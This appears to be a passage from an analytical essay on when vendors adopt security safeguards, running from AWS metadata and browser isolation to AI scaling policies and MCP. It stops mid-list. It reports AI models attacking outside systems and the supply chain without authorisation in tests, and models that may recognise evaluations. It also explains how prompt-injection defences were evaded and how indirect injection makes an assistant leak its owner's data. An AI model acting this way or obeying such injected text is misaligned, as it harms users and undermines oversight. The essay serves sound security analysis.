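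The bank did make those mistakes. But when AWS released version 2, three months after Schmidt's letter, it listed misconfigured firewalls first among the four weaknesses the new version would guard against. According to AWS's own analysis, version 2 stops attackers from reaching the metadata service through such firewalls in the vast majority of cases. It would probably have blocked the intruder's route, though the intruder might have found another. In March 2019 the bank could have restricted access to the metadata service in other ways, but version 2 was not yet available.

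Capital One would have been much more likely to be protected if AWS had made version 2 the default earlier than if AWS had only offered it earlier as an option. If AWS had released it in 2018 and left it off, the bank would have had to choose to require it, and only 7% of instances in Datadog's sample required it in 2022. The bank may have been more careful than most customers.

AWS was also partly responsible for broad permissions. According to *EC2's most dangerous feature*, customers couldn't write some narrow rules in AWS's permission language, and a ready-made AWS policy let a management program read and write every file in a customer's S3 storage. In 2024, Datadog still found excessive permissions on more than 18% of instances.

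Blaming customers also becomes less convincing as more of them make the same mistake. In 2022, 95% of the organisations in Datadog's sample that used EC2 had at least one instance that did not require version 2. When almost every customer leaves a setting alone, the vendor's choice of default is a better explanation than customer carelessness, though carelessness may still explain an individual breach.

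Snowflake had a stronger case for holding its customers responsible, since they had lost their passwords and had not used the second login step it offered. But administrators who wanted to require that step had no way to do so, which weakened the case. The argument fails for Microsoft, because the hackers got in with Microsoft's own key and the customers had made no mistake, including those who had not paid for a more expensive plan.

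### What the changes would have broken

The vendors also argue that sudden changes break working systems, and this concern is valid for EC2. AWS warns that programs that depend on version 1 will stop working if a customer requires version 2. It also warns that the packet carrying the token is short-lived, which can cause problems for programs running in containers (isolated environments inside an instance). AWS could not have switched off version 1 everywhere in November 2019 without disrupting many customers.

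But most instances did not need version 1 by 2024. Datadog found that 70% had used only version 2 in the previous two weeks, but only 32% required it. If the instances that required it are among the 70%, another 38%, more than half of those that did not require version 2, could apparently have required it without breaking anything. This estimate is somewhat high, because two weeks of logs can miss a program that runs once a month.

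AWS could have found such machines, because since 2019 it has given customers a count of version 1 requests on each instance. It could have given notice, watched each old instance for several months and then switched off version 1 wherever nobody used it. Customers could easily have reversed the occasional mistake, because they can turn version 1 back on without restarting the instance.

The risk of breaking customers' programs explains less of the delay for S3. The step that remained after 2018 affected only new buckets, and a program that needed a public bucket could remove the block with one extra command. AWS's *Heads-Up* gave customers about four months' notice and said that most applications needed neither public buckets nor access control lists. AWS switched off access control lists at the same time, which had become possible only in 2021. Combining the two changes may account for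 part of the 53 months, but AWS could have applied the public-access block separately. Giving every customer Microsoft's logs would have broken nothing, though it would have used more storage and removed a reason to buy the premium licence.

Waiting did give AWS a better design. Google and Microsoft required programs to attach a fixed header to each metadata request, but AWS found that many flaws let an attacker set headers. AWS argues that its session token is always more effective. If it had required a header in 2014 and a token in 2019, customers would have had to update their software twice, but they would have had some protection during the five years in between, which included the Capital One theft.

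The delay also gave attackers time to find other routes. Datadog's 2026 study describes malware, hidden in code that developers download, that takes credentials from the metadata service. Version 2 does not stop it, because the malware runs on the instance and can request a session token like any other program. Long-lived credentials are a further danger, and Azure still creates them by default for its AI services.

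## Safeguards built before anyone asked, from 2008 to 2026

AWS had five years of public warnings about its metadata service before it released a fix. Browser makers have sometimes acted much earlier, although they also risked breaking the many websites that depend on how a browser behaves. The best-documented cases come from Google and Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors.

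### Chrome's sandbox and Site Isolation

Until the late 2000s, most browsers ran as a single process, a running program with its own area of memory. A flaw in the code that draws web pages could let a malicious page install malware on the computer. Google's Chrome, released in September 2008, drew pages in separate renderer processes, each restricted by a sandbox that kept it away from the user's files and other programs.

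When Google built Chrome's sandbox, the danger was already known, because malicious pages were infecting users of other browsers. Chrome had no users yet, so Google could turn the sandbox on from the first release instead of retrofitting it.

The sandbox protected the computer from websites, but not websites from one another. A page can embed other sites' pages in frames, as many do for adverts, and Chrome could draw them all in one process. An attacker who took over that process could read the other sites' data or ask the browser for the cookies that keep a user logged in.

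Site Isolation gives each website its own process. Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, explain how it works:

1. When a frame loads a page, the main browser process works out the site from the address. All addresses under example.com count as one site, because a finer division could break up to 13.4% of page loads.
2. The browser draws the frame in a renderer process reserved for that site. A page with frames from four other sites needs five processes instead of one.
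3. A filter checks what each page requests from other sites. It lets pictures and scripts through but blocks files that probably hold private data.
4. The browser process refuses any request for another site's cookies or saved passwords, even if an attacker controls the renderer and forges the request.

This meant rebuilding much of the browser. Even searching for a word on a page became harder to implement, because Chrome had to collect results from several processes. About 350 people added or changed some 450,000 lines of code over five years. Reis and colleagues measured a memory overhead of 9–13% in practice, and pages took up to 2.25% longer to load.

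Google turned Site Isolation on for desktop users in mid-2018, so the work must have begun around 2013. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a weakness in the way processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. The processor discards the results of a wrong guess, but traces remain in its fast memory, and a program can recover data from them by careful timing. A web page could use this to read other data in its own process, even if the browser had no bugs. The surest defence was to keep other sites' data out of that process, as Site Isolation does.

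Reis and colleagues designed Chrome's Site Isolation to protect against bugs in the renderer, and they describe Spectre as unforeseen. Google's announcement, quoted in *Mitigating Spectre With Site Isolation in Chrome* (2018), presented the feature as a response to Spectre, so the project looks reactive if dated from the announcement. Google was lucky that the design also helped against Spectre, but a safeguard this broad makes such luck more likely, because separate processes limit what an attacker can reach however the attacker gets in.

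Without that head start, Firefox took much longer to add similar protection. The Hacker News (2021) reports that Mozilla began its own version in response to Spectre and started rolling it out in May 2021, 40 months after the disclosure, compared with about six for Chrome. In the meantime, browser makers reduced the precision of the clocks that web pages could use, which offered only partial protection. Mozilla is much smaller than Google, which probably explains some of the gap, but it also had Chrome's example to copy.

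Researchers have demonstrated Spectre attacks from web pages, but there is no well-documented case of anyone stealing data from browser users this way. The evidence on ordinary bugs is a little better. In the six months before Site Isolation launched, Chrome received nine reports of bugs that let one site read another's pages. In the six months after, it received two, and Site Isolation blocked both. These numbers are small and count reports rather than thefts, and researchers may have moved on to data that Site Isolation does not cover, such as images.

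Phones have less memory to spare, so Chrome 77 brought Site Isolation to Android only for sites that users log in to, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*.

### Rust in Android

Google had far more warning about memory-safety flaws, which include the buffer overflow that the 1988 Morris worm exploited. In another common type, a program keeps using memory it has already released. C and C++ leave programmers to avoid such mistakes, whereas the compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects most of them before the program can run.

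In 2021 Google began to support Rust for Android's low-level code. It used Rust mainly for new code and avoided a very expensive retrofit by leaving most of the old code as it was. According to Google's results, as reported by the security vendor ThreatDown, memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022 and to below 50 by 2024, and their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over six years. Google (2025) reports that the share dropped below 20% for the first time in 2025.

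The drop in the share of memory-safety flaws exaggerates the improvement a little, because Android's other vulnerabilities increased. The percentages imply about 70 others in 2019, when 223 memory-safety flaws made up 76% of the total, and about 150 in 2024, when just under 50 made up 24%. The number of memory-safety flaws is a better measure, and it still fell by more than three-quarters.

Google's engineers reversed changes written in Rust a quarter as often as other changes and spent 25% less time reviewing them (The Hacker News, 2025), although the company had expected the safer language to slow development. Vander Stoep (2025), who works on Android security at Google, calls the effect on delivery the biggest surprise and puts the density of memory-safety flaws in Rust code at a thousandth of that in Android's C and C++ code. These are the company's own comparisons, and teams may have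 chosen Rust for components that were easier to write. Still, the comparisons suggest that a vendor can overestimate how much a safeguard will slow its work, and so wait longer to adopt it than its own interests justify.

It is a stretch to call Google's adoption of Rust in Android anticipation. Google did act before the US National Security Agency (NSA) recommended memory-safe languages in November 2022, and it anticipated flaws in code that had not yet been written. But programmers had known about this kind of flaw for more than thirty years, and it had been causing harm for decades. According to Android's documentation, memory-safety bugs have been the top contributor to its vulnerabilities since the first release. Part of the delay is excusable, because Rust had no stable version until May 2015 and older memory-safe languages, such as the Java used for Android apps, were poorly suited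 to low-level code. That still leaves a delay of about six years after Rust became stable.

### Encryption against a computer that does not exist

When a browser connects to a website, the two agree on a secret key by exchanging messages that anyone on the network can see. An eavesdropper who wants the key has to solve a mathematical problem that is too hard for ordinary computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method that would let a large enough quantum computer solve it, though nobody has built one that large.

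Waiting for the first harm would be a mistake, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a computer that can break the encryption exists. Suppose a hospital sends a patient's file in 2024 that should stay private until 2044, and the computer arrives in 2035. A safeguard introduced on the day of the first decryption would have a lag of zero, but it would not protect the file. Recording leaves no trace, so a vendor cannot learn from attacks as Barth and colleagues' reactive defender does.

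Post-quantum key exchange replaces mathematics vulnerable to quantum computers with problems that should be hard for them too. Google began testing it in Chrome in July 2016 (Google, 2016). SC Magazine's *Google offers ‘New Hope’ for cryptanalysis resistant public-key crypto* reports that the test covered a small fraction of connections between desktop Chrome and Google's own servers. Google controlled both ends, so it didn't need anyone else's agreement.

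Google's engineers did not trust the new post-quantum algorithm, so they combined it with the existing one, and an attacker would have had to break both. One of them warned in Threatpost's *Google Testing Post-Quantum Cryptography in Chrome* that even the computers of the time might be able to break the new algorithm. Google also planned to end the Chrome test within two years so that its choice of algorithm would not become a standard by accident.

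In 2018 Google and Cloudflare tested two more candidates, each combined with the older method. According to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), researchers completely broke one of them, SIKE, in 2022. The connections in the test were still no weaker than ordinary ones, because they also used the older method.

The other candidate's keys were so large that the browser's opening message no longer fitted into one network packet. Some internet equipment had been built on the assumption that it always would, so a small but significant fraction of connections failed. Chrome's developers had to track down the makers of the faulty equipment, and Cloudflare thinks Chrome would otherwise have deployed the protection about five years earlier.

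Cloudflare turned on post-quantum key exchange for nearly all its customers in October 2022. Chrome made it the default on desktop computers in March 2024, Firefox followed that November, and Apple began its rollout in the autumn of 2025. By late October 2025, the new method protected most human, rather than bot, traffic with Cloudflare, and the share had passed 65% by April 2026.

Coverage was much lower on Cloudflare's connections to its customers' own servers, only 3.7% of which supported the new method in 2025. More people had to act there because the servers belong to a great many organisations, whereas a handful of browser makers can protect most of the web's visitors.

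Cloudflare does not charge for the protection. Its largest expense was internal. In 2023 it asked every engineering team to stop work, list the connections its products relied on and upgrade them, much as Microsoft had stopped work on Windows in 2002. Moving early also caused problems for others. Some vendors created post-quantum signing keys before the standards were settled and did not keep the short seed used to generate them. To accommodate these keys, the standards body had to allow an inferior format that almost everyone involved would have preferred to drop.

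Governments also acted early. NIST opened its competition for post-quantum algorithms in 2016, and in 2022 the US government set a target of finishing the move to post-quantum cryptography by 2035. Cloudflare credits early official timelines with much of the industry's progress. The migration is therefore partly a case of regulators asking for a safeguard in time, as the US military did with the Orange Book.

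### Two tests in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new attack on the mathematics behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. The standards rely on the difficulty of finding certain points in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The attack exploits extra structure that the standards use to keep keys small.

A panel of cryptographers had seen the results two weeks earlier. Their report, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), finds that the attack needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best known attacks. Even 2<sup>1000</sup> operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. The result matters because it shows one way of scaling up the standards would add much less security than experts had believed. The panel expects the attack to improve.

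NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards and that organisations should adopt them faster. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that Anthropic was "somewhat less confident" about the long run. The defence has survived this test, but it may face harder ones. CIRG recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics and building systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) had already surveyed ways of making such replacements. Both measures help a defender who must build early but may have chosen the wrong algorithm.

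The second test concerned the older cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) revealed on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Otto had linked the NSA's advisory of 2 December to the lattice papers, but the companies say it referred to these other discoveries.

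The companies have not named the affected algorithms. If the weaknesses affect key exchange, connections that already combine the old and new methods should still be safe. A defence against quantum computers would then be protecting people from a danger its designers did not anticipate, as Site Isolation did with Spectre.

Digital signatures, which prove that a website or software update is genuine, are less protected against quantum computers. In October 2025, no public website certificate used post-quantum signatures. Vendors had a good reason to wait. An attacker must break the key before a connection takes place to forge a signature on it, so recorded traffic does not help. Cloudflare (2026) wrote in April that if quantum computers are far off, upgrading signatures adds nothing but effort.

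But by then, estimates of the size of quantum computer needed to break encryption keys had fallen sharply. In 2025 the estimate for one widely used type of key fell from about 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, to under a million. In 2026 a study of a different design put the figure for another type of key at 10,000. Cloudflare set a 2029 deadline for upgrading everything, including signatures. In December Cloudflare (2026) moved the deadline to 2027, citing research accelerated by AI. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had expected to take several years, now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. A US executive order had already moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030.

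Waiting to upgrade signatures was defensible on the estimates available in 2022. But Cloudflare wrote in April that the upgrade would take years, and vendors that waited may now have only about a year to do it. The real-option argument for waiting assumes that a firm can still act once it learns more, but it can't act in time if the work takes longer than the time left after the warning.

### Public key pinning

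A safeguard built in advance can also cause harm of its own. A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by one of many certificate authorities. A browser accepts a certificate from any authority it trusts, so an intruder who breaks into one authority can impersonate almost any site.

In 2011 Google built a list of acceptable keys for its own websites into Chrome, a technique called pinning. The list reached ordinary users in August and later that month exposed a forged Google certificate from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that intruders had broken into. The intruders had used the certificate to spy on some 300,000 people, mostly in Iran. Chrome rejected it, while other browsers accepted it until their makers stopped trusting DigiNotar.

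HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP) offered the same protection to every website. Google's engineers led the design, Chrome supported it from 2014, and the internet's standards body published it in April 2015. A site told its visitors' browsers which keys to remember and for how long. If the site later presented a certificate that matched none of those keys, the browser refused to connect, and the visitor could not override the refusal.

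A site that lost its keys, or replaced its certificate carelessly, therefore locked out its own returning visitors. This happened in 2016 to *Smashing Magazine*, a publication for web developers. The owner could not undo the mistake, because visitors' browsers stored the list and could keep it for weeks. An attacker who briefly controlled a site could also pin their own keys and demand a ransom to give them up.

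HPKP's designers had foreseen both problems, so the standard required every site to pin a spare key and included a warning about hostile pins. But they overestimated how many site owners would manage the keys safely, or would want to try. Fewer than one in a thousand popular sites adopted HPKP. Google announced in October 2017 that it would remove HPKP from Chrome, and did so in January 2019.

The danger remained, but by then Certificate Transparency offered a safer defence. It requires authorities to record new certificates in public logs, where a site's owner can spot a forgery. Chrome made this compulsory for new certificates in 2018. Logging may reveal a forged certificate only after someone has used it, whereas a pin blocks the certificate outright. But logging requires almost no work from site owners and cannot lock anyone out. In this case, speeding up the response to attacks worked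 better than trying to prevent them.

The table dates the four projects by the usual method.

| Date | Site Isolation | Rust in Android | Post-quantum key exchange | HPKP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Renderer bugs, before 2013; Spectre, January 2018 | 1988 | 1994 | By 2011 |
| First harm | None clearly documented | 1988 | None documented | August 2011 |
| Availability | Before mid-2018, as an option for companies | 2021 (about 33 years) | October 2022 on Cloudflare's servers | 2014 (about 3 years) |
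| Default | Mid-2018 on desktop | 2021 for some new code (about 33 years) | March 2024 in desktop Chrome | Never |
| Coverage | Mid-2018 for desktop Chrome | Not documented | October 2025 for traffic to Cloudflare | Never |

### What made early work possible

Pinning is the clearest comparison because Google used the same idea against the same attack twice, with opposite results. The list built into Chrome worked because Google ran both the browser and the websites, and could correct a mistake in either. HPKP failed because it left pinning to site owners who lacked the expertise and could not undo a mistake. Control also explains why post-quantum key exchange spread quickly among browsers and slowly among customers' servers. Hosted model APIs and open protocols also differ in how much control the vendor has.

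Control is less important if a mistake does little harm. Chrome's developers first tried Site Isolation on browser extensions, which affected about 1% of page loads, and then on sites that companies chose. Those companies reported at least 24 problems before the general release. The early post-quantum tests fell back on the older method if the new one proved weak, but HPKP had no fallback.

Early projects also need people who can judge a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. Google and Cloudflare employ researchers who publish on browser security and cryptography, and both companies kept them on the same problem for years. Few customers could have told Google in 2013 to run different websites in separate processes, so a vendor guided only by requests would probably not have started that work.

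Self-interest may have contributed to Google's early work on Site Isolation. A stolen login cookie can open a Gmail account, so Google would bear some of the harm from a weak browser. It had also suffered a serious break-in in 2009, when attackers used a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, though Reis and colleagues do not connect that attack to Site Isolation. A firm in this position bears a larger share of the loss than most vendors do, which makes early work more attractive in the economic models.

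These successes come from rich companies, and projects abandoned before release rarely leave a public record. We can therefore learn from these cases what makes early work feasible, but not how often it is worthwhile. A start-up that sells an agent framework cannot spend five years rebuilding it for a danger that may never appear. It can still do what Google did in 2008 and include a sandbox in the first release, before any customer has built something that the sandbox would break.

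## Safeguards tied to model capability, from 2023 to 2026

Google could put a sandbox in Chrome's first release because malicious web pages were already infecting other browsers. AI companies have a harder timing problem because they release new models every few months without knowing in advance which one will be able to help somebody build a weapon. Since 2023, some of them have therefore adopted capability-triggered safeguards. These are protections that companies promise to have in place when a model reaches a stated level of ability, even if no customer has asked for them and nobody has been hurt.

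Each promise is an if-then rule with four parts. A threshold describes the dangerous ability, such as giving an ordinary science graduate significant help with a biological weapon. An evaluation tests whether a model has that ability. A protection has to be ready by the time a model has the ability. The consequence of a missing protection is usually a pause in training or a delayed release.

Such rules are especially suited to catastrophic risks. In arguing for reacting to attacks, Barth and colleagues assume that the defender survives each attack and learns from it, which nobody can assume about an engineered pandemic.

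### Anthropic's levels and the early use of ASL-3

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Unlike the germs at the highest biosafety levels, the systems covered by the higher ASLs did not yet exist, so Anthropic left those levels for later and compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it". The company promised to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to build models outran its ability to meet the safety requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this promise perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

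The evaluations were hard to carry out as planned. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on the policy's web page that, after a year, it had finished one round three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area, it had not designed the tests to show the required safety margin. Anthropic responded in October 2024 by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six. It also loosened the rule on margins because it could not predict them confidently.

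The same revision also made the policy stricter in one respect, by requiring the stronger protections unless Anthropic could make the case that a model was well below a threshold. The rule first led to stronger protections on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The company had not determined whether the model needed that level but could no longer rule it out, according to *Activating ASL3 Protections*.

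Under ASL-2, Anthropic trained its models to refuse requests for help with weapons of mass destruction and guarded against opportunistic theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. ASL-3 added classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations in real time and block dangerous content, though Anthropic exempts some users from the blocking. Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers afterwards to look for jailbreaks, tricks for getting past a model's restrictions. To make the weights harder to steal, it limited outbound traffic from its systems, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*.

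The ASL-3 protections were on by default from the new model's first day because Anthropic had started early. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing when its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require them. There is no documented case of a mass-casualty weapon built with a Claude model's help, but such attacks are so rare that this is weak evidence that the protections worked.

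Anthropic had also made the requirements easier to meet. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define evaluations for each level before building models at the level below. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it narrowed ASL-3's security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised the company for changing its commitments.

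Anthropic justified the second change by arguing that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by an employee. The argument is sensible, but outsiders would have trusted it more readily if the company had made it long before the deadline.

### The revision of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) split this commitment into two lists. One contains measures the company plans to take whatever its competitors do, and the other contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" on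 its own.

Anthropic justified the change with a collective-action argument, saying that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. If five companies each created a fifth of the risk, a pause by one would remove at most a fifth, and less if its customers moved to the other four.

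Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead in building a model that could dramatically accelerate research but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic can't. Version 3.0 also introduced public risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

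Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the revision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the company had always been able to change the policy, and that it had specifically warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions.

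Both can be right, since people may plan around a promise that its maker is formally free to withdraw. Lawmakers did something similar when they drew on company frameworks of this kind, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

Anthropic's argument is weaker on timing. The company wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and if the old policy already had an exit for that situation, Anthropic could have kept its promise until then. One reply is that a company in the middle of a race has little time to write a new policy. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that when Anthropic adopts a safety practice, rivals often follow because job candidates ask about it. If that effect is as strong as he believes, a unilateral commitment does more good than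 the five-company example suggests.

### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI published its own if-then rules, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It rewrote them in April 2025 and added a clause letting the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model can receive the framework's highest rating, Critical, if it finds unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and works out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

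On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this ability in its unreleased model Astra. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Four weeks later it released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls its first model to reach Critical. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company tightened the model's isolation, encrypted saved copies of it and monitored its use of tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that only a group of testers would initially get the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

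Outside tests help assess whether OpenAI gave its warning too soon. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of hard challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none in the top category. These results show a large increase in ability but don't settle whether Astra deserved the highest rating. OpenAI gave its warning while this was still uncertain, which left it four weeks to strengthen the protections before release.

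### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

A company can also keep a model off the market, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the model could find more than ten thousand flaws in networks that experts had believed to be highly secure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

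Withholding a model protects everyone from the first day and disrupts no customers, since none have built on it yet. The vendor gives up general sales, and the protection lasts only until somebody else releases a comparable model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the attack. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without supervision, trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months in 2025. AISI has since found that the gap is narrower, though it does not know whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in capability. A delay of some months still gives software makers time to repair flaws.

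Anthropic made this decision although no threshold in its policy specifically covered cyberattacks. Version 3.0 of the policy listed four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems and one for automated research. An if-then rule covers only the dangers its writers thought to list, so a company also needs people who can act on a danger that isn't listed.

### Late evaluations and moving thresholds

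The design depends on evaluations that detect an ability early, and AI abilities have grown faster than evaluators expected. AISI estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by the time a human expert needs. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes. In six months, the length grows 1.7-fold at the slower rate and 2.4-fold at the faster one. Companies also test models before release, so a long interval between evaluations matters most for models they use internally.

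Tests can also miss abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes, and that abilities may change suddenly as models grow.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how a late evaluation and a rewritten trigger can combine. The company worries that AI systems doing its research could speed up progress until people lose control of it. In February 2026 it set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress into one, and it revised the definition in April and July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the example of models whose effective scale normally grows 9-fold a year. At double the rate of progress, they would grow 81-fold in a year, because two years of 9-fold growth would happen in one.

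In the July version, Anthropic also settled a disputed case. It does not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress slow down enough to keep the overall pace the same. It reasons that the existing trend may then continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. But people may also lose track of research that machines do at a steady pace.

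In August Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) states that METR, an independent evaluator that saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

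On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models. A week earlier it had admitted that it had recognised such accelerations only after they happened. Counting expected progress towards the threshold is an improvement, because the research behind a trend is finished by the time the trend appears in test results. But it also makes the decision harder to check, since Anthropic has not made some of its forecasts public.

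Reaching the threshold did not automatically trigger a pause. At that point, the company plans measures including logging all critical development work, ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he said no specific incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). An earlier pause was reactive. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped some training after their models attacked outside systems during tests.

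| | Weapons (ASL-3) | Cyberattacks (Critical) | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company first set out the trigger | September 2023 | December 2023 | October 2024 |
| Company could not rule it out, or judged it met | May 2025 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
| Protection | In force at release, May 2025 | In force at release, September 2026 | Some measures in place, others planned |
| Promise changed before the trigger | Yes | Yes | Yes, repeatedly |

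A government could set thresholds that apply to all competing companies and that those companies can't rewrite. In June 2026 a US executive order told agencies to develop a classified test for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) explains that developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release, but the programme is voluntary. That month, OpenAI argued in a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no single company should decide the pace of AI. Amodei now wants a law that blocks the training or release of models above certain thresholds unless safety also improves. Such a law would solve the collective-action problem within one country, though regulators would have the same trouble measuring the thresholds.

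### What reaches the agent platforms

These frameworks mainly address catastrophic misuse, theft of models and loss of control over AI. Some of the protections pass automatically to products built on a model. For example, a start-up that builds an agent on Claude normally gets the ASL-3 classifiers. But these classifiers are designed to block help with weapons, so they would not stop an agent from forwarding a company's invoices when an attacker's email tells it to.

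Anthropic limits the policy to catastrophic risks and handles others separately. Its testing has had a similar focus. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October 2026, three months early, the company met a goal to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. That goal covered chemical and biological weapons.

OpenAI's protections for Astra cover more of what agents do, because they include monitoring that can stop the model's own unauthorised actions. In late September OpenAI (2026) added a section on "dots", its always-on agents that run on Astra, to the model's safety documentation. That month AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain (the shared code other programs depend on) without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did, so the monitoring has more unauthorised actions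 to stop.

A company that runs an agent platform still decides which files an agent can open, which passwords it holds and whether a person must approve a payment. Neither framework sets those permissions. An agent with access to a customer's whole database can delete it by following one bad instruction, even if its model is far below every threshold.

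## Agent tools and the Model Context Protocol, from 2022 to 2026

What an agent can open, send or delete depends on how its developer connects it to tools. Since late 2024, many developers have used the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this. Its maintainers publish every revision and hold much of the debate about it in public, so its history is unusually easy to date.

The main danger became public two years before MCP did. After Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, developers proposed several fixes. Goodside suggested marking the untrusted text as quoted data, but another developer found wording that seemed to get around the quotation marks. Others proposed using a second AI prompt to detect attacks, but Willison published an example in which the attacker included an instruction to report that nothing was wrong, and the checker followed it. By 16 September Willison (2022),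 in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, was writing that he knew how to stop the standard attacks on web software but had no reliable defence against prompt injection.

In those first examples, the attacker typed the malicious text into the application. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker could instead leave it in a web page, an email or a code repository and wait for somebody else's AI system to read it. They called this indirect prompt injection. It worked on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which followed instructions on an open web page even when the user could not see them. They also described an assistant that reads an attacker's email, then collects and sends out its owner's personal data. They wrote that effective defences were "currently lacking". They first posted the paper in February 2023, 21 months before MCP's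 launch.

### How a client, a server and a tool description interact

MCP began in July 2024, when David Soria Parra of Anthropic was tired of copying text between Claude's desktop application and his code editor. He and his co-creator, Justin Spahr-Summers, recount this in Latent Space's *The Creators of Model Context Protocol* (2025). Every AI application needed its own connector to every data source, so ten applications and twenty sources required 200 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each source needs only one, for a total of 30. Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024.

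In the terms of Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024), the AI application is the host, and a client is the connector inside it. A server is a program that offers the application data or tools, which are functions the model can use. The word "server" misleads many people, because most MCP servers at first were programs that users installed on their own computers, as Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, pointed out. A typical exchange goes like this:

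1. The client asks the server which tools it offers. The server replies with a name for each tool, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs.
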